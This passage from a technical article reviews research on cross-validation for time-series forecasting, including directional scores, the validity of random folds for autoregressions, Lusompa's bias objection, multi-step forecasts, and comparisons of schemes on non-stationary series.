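In *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez (2014) studied directional scores, for which extra test data should be especially valuable. A *directional* score gives a forecast +1 if it predicts the right direction and −1 if it doesn't. Such a score may suit an investor who cares mainly about whether a price will rise or fall.

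Such a score discards most of the information in a forecast. The small series from the first section ends with 7 and then 17. When 7 is the last known value, forecasts of 8 and 16 both score +1, although 16 is much closer to the actual value. A forecast of 6 scores −1, although it is almost the same as 8. With only a few test values, two models can easily get the same directional score even if one forecasts noticeably better.

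Bergmeir and colleagues used three versions of the score:

- mean directional accuracy, the average of the +1s and −1s
- mean directional value, which multiplies each +1 or −1 by the size of the actual change before averaging
- mean directional percentage value, which also divides each change by the current value of the series

In the example, a correct forecast of the rise from 7 to 17 adds 10 to the second version's total. If 60% of forecasts get the direction right, the mean directional accuracy is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

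Bergmeir and colleagues simulated series from a third-order autoregression, drawing new coefficients each time, and fitted autoregressions with one to five lags. A second experiment used pairs of related series and *vector autoregressions*, which forecast each series from past values of both. Series lengths ranged from 50 to 600 values, with 1,000 simulations for each length. They used the first 70% of each series to test models and held out the last 30% as the unknown future. Blocked cross-validation had five folds, and the last-block test used only the final fold. For each scheme, they calculated the root mean squared difference between the estimated score and the score on the held-out 30%.

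The manuscript that they submitted in January 2013 gives these differences for series of 100 values and models with the correct number of lags:

| Model | Score | Blocked | Last block | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series, three lags | Directional accuracy | 0.182 | 0.276 | 34% |
| | Directional value | 0.905 | 1.182 | 23% |
| | Directional percentage value | 0.293 | 0.391 | 25% |
| Two series, two lags | Directional accuracy | 0.216 | 0.313 | 31% |
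| | Directional value | 0.277 | 0.397 | 30% |
| | Directional percentage value | 0.049 | 0.073 | 32% |

Blocks gave more precise estimates in every row, including for models with the wrong number of lags. Both schemes became more precise as the series grew longer, and the advantage of blocks was largest for short series.

A simple calculation suggests that the number of test forecasts explains most of this gain. Suppose each forecast has the same probability q of getting the direction right, independently of the others. The variance of the mean directional accuracy over n forecasts is then 4q(1 − q)/n. A series of 100 values has about 14 test values in the last block, 70 in all five blocks and 30 in the hidden part. The variance of the difference between the estimated and later scores is therefore about

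4q(1 − q) × (1/14 + 1/30) for the last block

4q(1 − q) × (1/70 + 1/30) for five blocks

Taking square roots shows that the typical difference is 33% smaller with five blocks, whatever the value of q. In the simulation, it was 34% smaller for a single series and 31% smaller for a pair. If q = 0.75, the formulas give differences of about 0.28 and 0.19, close to the 0.276 and 0.182 in the first row of the table. Even an analyst who knew the true value of q would see a typical difference of about 0.16, because the hidden part has only 30 values. Blocked cross-validation was therefore close to the best possible result in this test.

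This is good evidence against relying on a short last block, but it doesn't show that the test rows need to be in blocks. Bergmeir and colleagues did not compare these results with random folds, which would have tested just as many forecasts.

### The UK interest rate

Bergmeir and colleagues then applied both schemes to forecasts of the UK three-month Treasury bill rate, using quarterly data from 1965 to early 2011. They compared three vector autoregressions, each with two lags. All three included the interest rate. The first added inflation and economic growth, the second added only inflation, and the third added only growth.

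| Scheme | Variables | Directional accuracy | Directional value | Directional percentage value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | All three | 0.1778 | 0.0819 | 0.0165 |
| | Interest rate and inflation | 0.2444 | 0.1122 | 0.0152 |
| | Interest rate and growth | 0.1556 | 0.1013 | 0.0181 |
| Last block | All three | 0.1667 | −0.0048 | 0.0191 |
| | Interest rate and inflation | 0.1111 | −0.0161 | 0.0036 |
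| | Interest rate and growth | 0.1667 | −0.0048 | 0.0191 |

In the last block, the model with all three variables and the one with the interest rate and growth got the direction right in exactly the same quarters, so the block could not be used to tell them apart. The model with inflation made one more mistake, and its score is consistent with 20 correct directions out of 36, against 21 for each of the others. The negative directional values mean that the models tended to be wrong when the rate moved most.

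In blocked cross-validation, the models' directional accuracies over 180 forecasts correspond to 106 correct directions for the model with all three variables, 112 for the one with inflation and 104 for the one with growth. The model with inflation came first, although it had come last in the last-block test.

However, a procedure can separate models without ranking them correctly. The three scores disagree even under blocked cross-validation, where the model with inflation has the best directional accuracy and value but the worst percentage value. Bergmeir and colleagues held back no later data in this application, so there is no way to check which ranking was right.

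The two schemes also tested different periods. The last block covered roughly the final nine years, when the interest rate was fairly stable, while the other blocks went back to the 1960s. A forecaster in 2011 might have had good reason to care more about the recent period. The case for using the older blocks depends on the series being stationary, and the manuscript's test supported stationarity of the interest rate only at the 10% level. The manuscript concluded that blocked cross-validation "has considerable advantages" in this application. The abstract of the published paper says more cautiously that it "may have" them when samples are small.

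## When is ordinary cross-validation valid for an autoregression?

The 2012 experiments showed no practical harm from random folds, but they did not show why overlapping rows caused so little trouble. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2015) offered an explanation in their working paper, *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction*. They argued that standard K-fold cross-validation is possible because machine-learning methods usually forecast a series by regressing each value on its own past. In the published version, *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) narrowed the claim to purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors.

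### From past lags to uncorrelated errors

The argument has four steps:

1. A purely autoregressive model forecasts each value from a fixed number of earlier values and nothing else. It can't use the values after a test point as inputs, even if they are in the training data.
2. If the model has enough lags and a suitable form, it *nests* the true process, which means that some choice of its coefficients reproduces that process exactly. A close approximation is also good enough.
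3. Such a model can capture everything in the past that helps to predict the next value. Its errors are then just the fresh noise in each value, which is uncorrelated over time.
4. The noise in the training rows therefore gives no information about the noise in the test row, and a hidden row is as hard to predict as the next future value.

Hewamalage and colleagues likewise argue that if the forecast for one window doesn't depend on information from other windows, filling in a missing value in the middle of the series is no easier than forecasting the next value.

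The last step needs a proof, because neighbouring rows still share most of their values. The expected score is the noise variance plus the model's estimation error, minus twice the average product of the prediction and the noise. Lusompa writes that Bergmeir and colleagues assume the score is approximately the sum of the first two terms. They then split the estimation error into a variance and a squared bias, and examine how correlated noise would affect the variance.

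A first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ shows what happens to the variance. The error of the least-squares coefficient is

ρ̂ − ρ = Σ yⱼ₋₁εⱼ / Σ yⱼ₋₁²

The variance of the numerator is the sum of the expected value of yⱼ₋₁εⱼ × yₖ₋₁εₖ over all pairs of rows j and k. If k is the later row, everything in this product except εₖ is fixed before time k. Suppose the errors are *martingale differences*, meaning that their expected value is zero given everything that came before. Then the expected product is zero for every pair of different rows, and only the terms with j = k remain, as they would for independent rows. Overlapping rows therefore do not inflate the variance of the coefficient. If the errors are correlated, the terms for different rows also remain, and the variance can be much larger.

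Burman and Nolan first made this argument in 1992, according to Lusompa, and the 2018 paper reformulated their proof for autoregressions.

Bergmeir and colleagues supported the theory with a simulation study and a real-world example. They report that random K-fold cross-validation compared favourably with a test on the end of the series and with non-dependent cross-validation. It has an advantage over non-dependent cross-validation because that method discards many training rows, which brings almost no benefit if the errors are uncorrelated.

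### Too many lags and too few

A model with unnecessary lags satisfies the condition, while a model with too few does not. For example, suppose the true process is the second-order autoregression from an earlier section:

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.3yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

A model with four lags includes this two-lag process as a special case, because its last two coefficients can be zero. Its errors are uncorrelated, so cross-validation with random folds correctly measures the added prediction error from estimating two unnecessary coefficients. A model with one lag leaves some of the second lag's influence in its errors, so they remain correlated.

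The next table compares the real one-step error with the expected cross-validation score for 100 rows, both in multiples of the noise variance. The figures are large-sample approximations for leave-one-out cross-validation, normally distributed noise and models without a constant.

| Lags in the model | Real squared error | Cross-validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.110 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
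| 4 | 1.040 | 1.040 |

The one-lag model looks about 0.9% better than it is. The two-lag model is about 8% better than the one-lag model, so the bias is far too small to change their ranking. Random folds also rank the four-lag model correctly on average, although noise in any one series may still favour it.

This asymmetry suits machine-learning methods, which are usually more flexible than necessary. Bergmeir and colleagues describe cross-validation as a way to control overfitting in such models. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that K-fold cross-validation is suitable for autoregressions with too many lags, as long as they are not otherwise badly misspecified.

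The last condition matters because a large model can still have the wrong inputs. A neural network with one lag and a thousand weights can't recover information that is only in the second lag. It can also fit far more of the noise that its training and test rows share than a one-coefficient model can. The curve-smoothing experiments described earlier show how badly cross-validation can fail when a flexible method has correlated errors.

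*Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) gives the same warning about misspecified regressions, where the fitted relation is only the best available approximation to the true one. The review suggests using leave-one-out cross-validation with a gap for these regressions. It also describes the 2018 result as applying to independent errors, a stronger condition than uncorrelated errors. For example, daily financial returns can be nearly uncorrelated, but large movements cluster together, so their errors are not independent.

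### Checking the errors

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend testing the model's out-of-sample errors for autocorrelation, and they suggest the Ljung–Box test. If rₖ is the correlation between errors k steps apart, n is the number of errors and m is the number of lags to test, the statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m. If the errors are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, and a large value is evidence of autocorrelation. Hewamalage and colleagues treat such a result mainly as a reason to improve the model, for example by adding lags, because it has not used all the information in the series.

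In the one-lag model above, the correlation between errors is about −0.21 one step apart and 0.19 two steps apart. If a sample of 100 errors had exactly these correlations, a test of two lags would give Q ≈ 8.6, which is above the 5% threshold of 5.99, so the test would detect the missing lag.

Gabriel Caceres and Rob Hyndman wrote `CVar`, a function in the R package `forecast` that runs K-fold cross-validation and applies a Ljung–Box test for autocorrelation to the residuals. It works only with `nnetar`, which fits a neural network to lagged values, and it uses random folds unless the user asks for blocks. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) introduced the function with the broad claim that cross-validation suits any model whose predictors are lagged values of the series. The documentation, *CVar {forecast}*, adds the condition that the model's errors be uncorrelated. If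 the test is significant, the documentation advises against using the cross-validated errors because they may be too low. Its example uses five folds on annual lynx trappings in Canada.

By default, `CVar` tests 24 lags, which can hide a correlation confined to the first few. The 5% threshold is then 36.4. For 100 errors from the one-lag model, Q would average about 34, so the test would miss the correlation more often than not. This is a problem because Hewamalage and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation mainly for short series, where the test has the least power.

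In a very long series, by contrast, the test can detect correlations too small to matter, even though the bias they cause in a simple model has almost disappeared. A significant result shows that the model is probably missing something, but it doesn't measure how far the score is from the truth.

The test also finds only linear correlation. Suppose the errors are

εₜ = zₜ + 0.5zₜ₋₁zₜ₋₂

where the z terms are independent with mean zero. These errors are uncorrelated at every lag, but the product zₜ₋₁zₜ₋₂ makes them partly predictable, so they are not martingale differences. A Ljung–Box test has no systematic way to detect this.

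The choice of which errors to test also matters. Bergmeir, in a passage for *Forecasting* (2020), applies the condition to in-sample errors. The later advice to use out-of-sample errors is safer for very flexible models, because a network that nearly reproduces its training data has tiny in-sample errors, and their correlations may be of little use in judging its forecasts.

### Lusompa's objection

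In November 2025, Lusompa challenged the step that treats the score as noise plus estimation error. That sum leaves out the average product of prediction and noise, E(m̂ᵢεᵢ), where m̂ᵢ is the prediction for row i from a model fitted without it. If this average is not zero, the score is biased even when the errors are martingale differences.

For a linear regression, the prediction is m̂ᵢ = xᵢβ̃₋ᵢ, where xᵢ contains the inputs in row i and β̃₋ᵢ contains the coefficients estimated from the other rows. If the rows are independent, the average separates into two factors:

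E(m̂ᵢεᵢ) = E(xᵢεᵢ) × E(β̃₋ᵢ) = 0

The first factor is zero because the inputs are uncorrelated with the noise. The factors can be separated only because β̃₋ᵢ is unrelated to row i.

In a first-order autoregression, the noise in a held-out target remains in the training data. If the analyst leaves out the row with input yᵢ₋₁ and target yᵢ, the next row still has yᵢ as its input, and yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ. The noise εᵢ also affects yᵢ₊₁ with weight ρ, yᵢ₊₂ with weight ρ² and so on, so the coefficient estimated from the remaining rows depends on εᵢ.

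The martingale condition doesn't remove this dependence. It ensures that εᵢ has mean zero given earlier values, but β̃₋ᵢ also depends on later values. The condition makes the errors uncorrelated, but it doesn't determine the mean of a more complicated expression, such as a ratio in which the same noise affects the numerator and the denominator.

Lusompa writes out this ratio for the first-order autoregression and concludes that it will not average zero in general, but does not calculate its value. A very short series is enough to confirm the point. Let ρ = 0.5 and y₀ = 2, and let each noise term be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The analyst leaves out the row that predicts y₁ and estimates the coefficient by least squares, without a constant, from the rows that predict y₂ and y₃. Averaging over the later noise gives:

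| Noise ε₁ | Value y₁ | Average fitted coefficient | Average prediction of y₁ | Average prediction × noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

If ε₁ had no effect on the training data, the average prediction would be the same in both rows of the table, and the product of ε₁ and the prediction would average zero. The product actually averages (0.75 − 1)/2 = −0.125. The score subtracts twice this amount, so the expected squared error for the hidden row is 0.25 too high. Two training rows are far too few in practice, but the example satisfies the martingale condition and uses the correct model.

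The bias can differ between candidate models, so Lusompa warns that it could change which one cross-validation selects. Lusompa also questions whether the 2018 argument about variance is relevant. An analyst who wants the model with the smallest estimation error already counts any variance caused by correlated noise. Showing that this variance is no larger than usual also does not make the missing product zero.

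Lusompa concedes that the product averages zero when the last row is the test row, because every training row then comes before it. The same is true at each origin of a rolling-origin test. The product would also average zero for every row under *strict exogeneity*, which requires the noise to average zero given all past and future inputs. An autoregression can't meet this condition, because today's noise is part of tomorrow's input.

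The bias also disappears as the series grows, because the estimated coefficients converge to constants and one noise term hardly affects them. Lusompa also notes that Bergmeir and colleagues assumed only that the formula was approximately true. The objection's algebra is correct, so the practical disagreement is over how good the approximation is in a short series. Lusompa released the first version of the paper on 24 November 2025 and revised it on 8 December.

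### How large is the bias?

Lusompa does not estimate the size of the bias. The rough calculation below, which is not from that paper, covers only a correctly specified first-order autoregression with independent, normally distributed noise.

Write aᵢ = yᵢ₋₁εᵢ. For a model without a constant, the product of prediction and noise is

m̂ᵢεᵢ = ρaᵢ + aᵢ × (Σ aⱼ / Σ yⱼ₋₁²)

where both sums run over the training rows. The term ρaᵢ averages zero. If the denominator were a constant, the rest would average zero too, because the later noise term in every pair aᵢaⱼ has mean zero given everything before it. So the bias comes entirely from random variation in the denominator.

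With T rows, the denominator is about Tγ, where γ is the variance of the series. Expanding its reciprocal around that value gives two contributions of order 1/T² to the average product for a row in the middle of the series:

−8ρ²γ/T² and +8ρ²γ/T²

These cancel, which leaves a bias smaller than order 1/T². Most models also estimate a constant, however, and then the contributions do not cancel. The average product becomes approximately

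4ρσ² / ((1 − ρ)T²)

where σ² is the noise variance. The score is too low by twice this amount if ρ is positive. Estimating the two coefficients adds about 2σ²/T to the squared forecasting error. Both amounts appear below as percentages of the noise variance:

| Coefficient ρ | Rows | Estimation error | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 2% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2% | 0.72% |
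| 0.9 | 400 | 0.5% | 0.045% |

This bias is negligible for error estimation, because with 100 rows, random noise alone gives the score a standard error of about 14% of the noise variance. The bias matters more for model selection, because most of that noise cancels when the analyst compares two models on the same rows. With ρ = 0.9 and 100 rows, the bias is more than a third of the estimation error and could affect a choice between models that forecast almost equally well.

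The expansion is least reliable in that case because the autocorrelation is strong compared with the length of the series. Other kinds of noise could also give a larger bias. For example, if large shocks cluster, the errors can still be martingale differences, but the denominator varies more.

Aue and Burman (2018), in *Estimation of prediction error in time series*, give a useful way to judge a bias of this size. They write the expected squared forecasting error as

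σ² + β₀ + β₁/n + β₂/n²

where β₀ is the squared bias of the model itself, and β₁ and β₂ depend on the model and the process. They develop corrections for estimates of this error and recommend removing only the bias of order 1/n. Removing the 1/n² part as well seems to make the estimate more variable. By that standard, an analyst could usually ignore Lusompa's bias in a well-specified autoregression of reasonable length.

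An analyst who is still concerned can leave a gap between the training and test rows. Lusompa suggests block methods, including the one by Burman, Chow and Nolan. In a first-order autoregression, the influence of the hidden noise on later values is multiplied by ρ at each step, so deleting the nearest rows removes most of it. After four steps, less than 7% remains when ρ = 0.5, but about 66% remains when ρ = 0.9, so the gap has to be much wider in the second case.

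### Forecasts several steps ahead

The 2018 condition fails for most *direct* multi-step forecasts, which use a separate regression for each horizon. For two steps ahead, the first-order autoregression becomes

yₜ = ρ²yₜ₋₂ + εₜ + ρεₜ₋₁

The model predicts yₜ from yₜ₋₂, with error εₜ + ρεₜ₋₁. The next error is εₜ₊₁ + ρεₜ, so both contain εₜ. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring errors is about 0.50 even though the model is correct. In general, the errors of h-step-ahead forecasts can be correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. Adding lags does not remove this correlation because the shared noise occurs after the forecast origin.

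Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, worked out the effect on the score. For a regression with k coefficients and n observations, the real squared forecasting error is approximately the average in-sample squared error plus

2σ²B/n

where σ² is now the variance of the h-step error. For one-step forecasts whose errors are martingale differences with constant variance, B equals k. Leave-one-out cross-validation and Akaike's criterion in effect use k at every horizon, but overlapping errors usually make B larger.

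Hansen illustrates this with inputs that follow separate first-order autoregressions with coefficient ρ and are independent of the errors. Each error is an equally weighted sum of h noise terms. In this setting,

B = k × [1 + 2 Σ ρʲ(1 − j/h)]

where j runs from 1 to h − 1. As ρ approaches 1, B approaches kh, so the usual penalty is too small by a factor equal to the horizon. With ρ = 0.9, B is about 3.5k at four steps and 8.2k at twelve.

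With four coefficients and 100 observations, leave-one-out cross-validation would understate the squared error by roughly 20% of the error variance for four-step forecasts and 58% for twelve-step forecasts. Hansen chose this setting for its simplicity, and the large-sample formula is only a rough guide when the correction is this large. Still, overlapping errors are a much more serious problem than the bias Lusompa found in one-step forecasts.

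Hansen's remedy is *leave-h-out* cross-validation. To test the forecast of yₜ, the analyst fits the model without the observations from t − h + 1 to t + h − 1. This removes 2h − 1 observations, or 23 for a twelve-month horizon, unless t is near either end of the series. It is the same as h-block cross-validation with a gap of h − 1 on each side. The gap doesn't depend on the number of lags, because it is meant to separate correlated errors, not to remove every shared value.

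The method tests one observation at a time, but for least squares the analyst doesn't have to refit the model for each one. Hansen gives a formula for computing each leave-h-out error from the full-sample fit and a small matrix for the omitted rows.

The theoretical support is preliminary. Hansen's theorem establishes only that the gap between the expected score and the real error vanishes in large samples, which is also true of leave-one-out. The proof sketch contains a stronger result: the remaining bias is of order n^(−3/2), which is smaller than the 1/n penalty being corrected.

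Hansen also tested the method on simulated first-order autoregressions of 50 observations, with forecasts 4, 8 and 12 steps ahead. The candidates were a regression with a constant and several lags, and a forecast that was always zero. Averaging the two with weights chosen by leave-h-out gave the lowest error except at four steps ahead with strong autocorrelation. When autocorrelation was strong, the criteria that allowed for overlapping errors did much better than the leave-one-out versions at the longer horizons.

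The distortion may matter less when all the candidates are long autoregressions. Hansen points out that choosing between k and k + 1 lags then depends on one small coefficient, for which the usual penalty is about right.

### Other models outside the theorem

The theorem also assumes a stationary series. A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise, is not stationary, but it becomes stationary after *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Hewamalage and colleagues consider ordinary cross-validation valid after a transformation that makes the series stationary, provided the model is a pure autoregression of the transformed values. Differencing avoids the preprocessing leaks described earlier because it uses no later values.

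The result does not cover recurrent neural networks or exponential smoothing because their forecasts also depend on an internal state, and deleting random rows disrupts that state. Hewamalage and colleagues regard rolling-origin evaluation as the only feasible choice for these models. They add that exponential smoothing can work well with the short training sets at the earliest origins.

Models with outside regressors, such as temperature in a model of electricity demand, are not pure autoregressions either, so the 2018 theorem does not cover them. Including these regressors may remove correlation from the errors, but leaving out an important one can put its slow movements into the errors. Cooper and colleagues note that large-sample results support both generic schemes, such as K-fold, and specialised ones for dependent data, but their experiments show that these schemes can behave very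 differently in a short series.

### Misspecified models in large samples

One such large-sample result does not require the model to be correct. Lunde and Shalizi (2017), in *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series*, studied how to construct confidence intervals for forecasting error and derived a result for K-fold cross-validation along the way. They define the error to estimate as the long-run average loss of the fitted model on the continuation of the same series. For a fixed number of folds, they show that

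√n × (cross-validation score − real error)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and finite variance as the number of observations n grows. The score therefore converges to the real error, even if the model has too few lags and its errors remain correlated.

The result replaces the assumption of a correct model with conditions on the series and the fitting procedure. The series must be stationary and bounded, and dependence between distant values must fade quickly. The loss and the fitted coefficients must respond smoothly to small changes in the distribution of the data. Lunde and Shalizi show that autoregressions fitted by least squares meet the smoothness conditions under squared error, even if the true process is not linear.

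Their argument relies on separate, consecutive stretches of a series becoming independent in large samples, because only values near a boundary are strongly related to the other stretch, and these become a negligible share of the data. This is true of blocked folds but not of random folds, which separate neighbouring rows however long the series is. With random folds, the score for a simple autoregression should still converge, because every fold increasingly resembles the whole distribution, but the variance derived from their argument need not apply.

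Convergence can also be slow. Lunde and Shalizi ran five-fold cross-validation 10,000 times on each of several simulated processes, using an autoregression with two lags. With 50 or 100 observations, the normal approximation was poor and extreme scores were much too common, but the approximation improved in longer series. The printed coefficients for one process would make it non-stationary, so that part of the simulation may contain a misprint or fall outside the theorem.

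The result is more useful for error estimation than for model selection. A bias of order 1/n still goes to zero as n grows when multiplied by √n, so the theorem doesn't rule out the understatement in the underfitted one-lag model or Lusompa's smaller bias. But the increase in error from estimating an extra coefficient is also of order 1/n. A score can therefore converge to the right error for every candidate and still be biased enough to affect the choice between two models that forecast almost equally well.

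## Which scheme comes closest to the true error on real series?

Bergmeir's experiments and the theorem for autoregressions both concern stationary series, but prices, sales and temperatures often drift, jump or become more variable. The most direct test of which scheme works on such series is *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, by Vitor Cerqueira, Luis Torgo and Igor Mozetič. Their 2019 preprint used 62 real series, and the version published in 2020 used 174.

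They thought the earlier experiments had given cross-validation an unfair advantage, because it used several parts of each series for testing while the alternative used only the last block. Tashman had long recommended using several test periods. They also objected that the series were all stationary and mostly artificial, and expected real ones to give different results.

### Eleven schemes on 174 series

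The 174 series came from finance, physics, economics, energy and meteorology, and many were hourly or daily. Each had at least 500 values, and the researchers cut the longest to 4,000. A statistical test for changes in the mean, variance or autocorrelation classified 97 series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. For comparison with Bergmeir's work, the researchers also simulated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes: a third-order autoregression, a moving average and a seasonal autoregression.

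Each scheme used only the first 70% of a series to estimate a model's one-step RMSE. To find the true error, the researchers fitted the model once to that whole 70% and measured its RMSE on the remaining 30%. They then ranked the schemes by the absolute difference between the estimate and the true error. The models were a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a rule-based regression and a penalised linear regression, all with past values as inputs.

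The schemes differ a lot in how much data they train on. If the first 70% of a series contains 1,000 values, the main ones work like this:

| Scheme | Training values | Values per test | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or blocked ten-fold cross-validation | 900 | 100 | 10 |
| Last block | 700 | 300 | 1 |
| Repeated holdout | 600 | 100 | 10 |
| Rolling origin in blocks, expanding | 100 to 900 | 100 | 9 |
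| Rolling origin in blocks, sliding | 100 | 100 | 9 |

*Repeated holdout* picks ten forecast origins at random. At each one, it trains on the 600 values before the origin and tests on the 100 after it. The origin must lie between 600 and 900, so every test value comes from the last 40% of the data.

The other five schemes were random folds with a gap, blocks with a gap, expanding blocks with a gap, and two rolling-origin tests that refit the model after each value.

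### Blocks for stationary series, late origins for changing ones

On the simulated series, cross-validation beat a test on the last block, as Bergmeir had found. But out-of-sample testing with several origins was often as good or better. Expanding blocks with a gap ranked first for the autoregression, blocked cross-validation with a gap for the moving average, and sliding blocks for the seasonal process, where the schemes differed little. This supports the complaint that much of cross-validation's advantage in the earlier comparison came from testing more than once.

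On the 97 stationary real series, the two blocked forms of cross-validation did best. They beat repeated holdout even when Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič counted differences of less than 2.5% as ties. Random folds did worst, with or without a gap. On the 77 non-stationary series, repeated holdout came first, blocked cross-validation next and ordinary random folds last.

These are average ranks, and each scheme's rank varied widely from series to series. Blocked cross-validation was the best scheme on more of the 174 series than any other, but no scheme was reliably best. The result therefore gives an analyst with one series only a sensible starting point.

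Most schemes tended to overestimate the error, but random folds tended to underestimate it, even with the gap. With ten folds and five lags, a gap of five leaves about 0.9¹¹ of the rows, or 31%, for training. None of these rows shares a value with a test row, so overlapping rows can't be the whole explanation. A likely cause is that random folds test each period with a model trained partly on the same period, so the model has already been fitted to whatever was unusual about it. A model that forecasts a future period has no data from that period.

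The two schemes that refit after every value also tended to underestimate the error, but this may be because of how the true error was defined. It came from a model that was fitted once and then used for as many as 1,200 values without refitting. A forecaster who refits after every value would make smaller errors than that model, so the lower estimates might be right for that forecaster.

### Should the model be fixed first?

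Hewamalage and colleagues accept that tests in time order are the safest choice for non-stationary series, but they criticise the evidence, partly because the models included nothing to handle non-stationarity. Flexible learning methods are usually good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation. A random forest, for example, forecasts an average of targets from its training data, so if the highest of those targets is 120, it can never forecast above 120, even when the series rises to 150. The researchers argue that any form of cross-validation is of limited value for choosing the settings of such an unsuitable model.

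More importantly, they think "non-stationary" is too broad a category, and that the right way to model and test a series depends on how it changes. If the process changes gradually, the latest data may already show the change, so testing at the end of the series makes sense. Cross-validation can still suit a series that becomes stationary once the analyst removes a fixed trend or applies a transformation such as differencing. They cite a comparison by Salles and co-authors that found no single best transformation, although differencing and moving-average smoothing generally worked best for trends in its data.

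The earlier example of a level that jumps from 100 to 120 for the last 20 of 100 months shows how much a transformation can change. The crude model forecast the average of its training data. If the analyst instead differences the series and forecasts a change of zero, the mean squared errors become:

| | Average of the training data | No change from last month |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 65 | 6 |
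| Five blocks | 101 | 6 |
| Last block | 401 | 22 |
| Future values at the new level | 257 | 2 |

Fixing the model reduces the future error from 257 to 2, which matters far more than any choice of split. The jump now affects only one forecast. Cross-validation comes closer to the true error than the last block does because it averages that one large error over 99 forecasts, while the last block averages it over 20.

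Still, the criticism doesn't refute the result. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič report similar conclusions for all three kinds of model, including linear regression, which can extrapolate. Their 2019 preprint also lists how many times they differenced each of its 62 series to deal with trends, and tests in time order still gave the most accurate estimates on the real data. Differencing removes a drifting level, but the variance and autocorrelation can still change.

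The two sides also have different purposes. An accurate score for a hopeless model does little to help an analyst choose settings, but an analyst deciding whether to deploy that model needs to know it is hopeless. Random folds are the scheme most likely to hide this.

### Which kinds of change matter?

Researchers can settle the point about different kinds of non-stationarity with an experiment in which they control how the process changes. In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, Schnaubelt (2019) simulated 1,000 autoregressive series for each setting. Each series had 10,000 values and one to five lags, and one feature changed over time, such as the mean, the coefficients or the noise variance. The schemes estimated the error from the first 80% of each series, and the last 20% gave the true error.

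The error measure was the share of the variance that the model failed to explain. The next table gives the root mean squared difference between each scheme's estimate and the true error for a linear regression, in percentage points. "Next block" and "all later values" are rolling-origin tests with expanding training sets that start at 40% of the data. They differ in how much data they test from each origin.

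| What changes | Random folds | Blocks | Next block | All later values | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean, in random jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Coefficients, falling steadily by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients, in random jumps | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients, in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
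| Noise variance, falling | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Hewamalage and colleagues are right that the best scheme depends on how the series changes. Blocked cross-validation estimates the true error most accurately when coefficients move in cycles or the noise variance falls, even though the series is non-stationary in both cases. Tests in time order do better when the coefficients change without returning to their old values. Jumps in the mean reduce accuracy mainly for random folds, while blocked cross-validation does about as well as the best tests in time order.

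A first-order autoregression shows why testing late in the available data works better when the coefficients fall steadily. Suppose the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.81 over the whole series, and only the first four-fifths are available to estimate the error over the last fifth. The unexplained share of the variance is one minus the squared coefficient. It averages about 25% over the first four-fifths and 33% over the last fifth, so cross-validation on the available data underestimates the later error by about eight percentage points. Testing on only the last tenth of the available data gives 31%, which is two points too low.

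Schnaubelt derives an approximation that also explains the role of series length. If the coefficient is φ₀ during training and φ₁ during the test, and the model trains on n values, the explained share of the variance is roughly

φ₁² − (φ₁ − φ₀)² − (1 − φ₀²)/n

(This leaves out a small term for change within the training period.) The first term is the lowest possible error at the time of the test. The second is the error added by outdated coefficients, which more old data can't reduce. The third is the error from estimating the coefficient, and it shrinks as n grows. Late tests come closer to future conditions in the first two terms, but cross-validation does better on the third because it trains on more data.

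The best scheme should therefore depend on the speed of the change and the length of the series, and in the simulations it did. When the coefficients fell by less than about 6% over 10,000 values, cross-validation and the rolling-origin tests were about equally accurate. Between 6% and 18%, the rolling-origin tests were best. Above 18%, testing on the last 10% alone was best, because even slightly older data had become misleading. With the fall fixed at 10%, cross-validation, especially with blocks, did best in series of fewer than about 2,000 values, and testing on the last 10% alone did best in the longest series.

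Schnaubelt then used real share prices to predict whether a company in the S&P 500 would do better than the median company on a given day. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew 250 companies and a period of about five years between 1990 and 2015, which left 250,000 rows after the inputs were calculated.

| Model | Random folds | Blocks | Next block | All later values | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
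| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The figures are again the typical mistakes in the estimates, in percentage points, but the error being estimated is now the share of wrong predictions. Small mistakes matter here because models for this kind of task are typically right only about 54% of the time, four points better than a coin toss. Random folds underestimated a random forest's error by 0.89 points on average, which would make that advantage look more than a fifth larger than it is. Testing on all later values underestimated the error by 0.17 points.

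### Tweets and sensor networks

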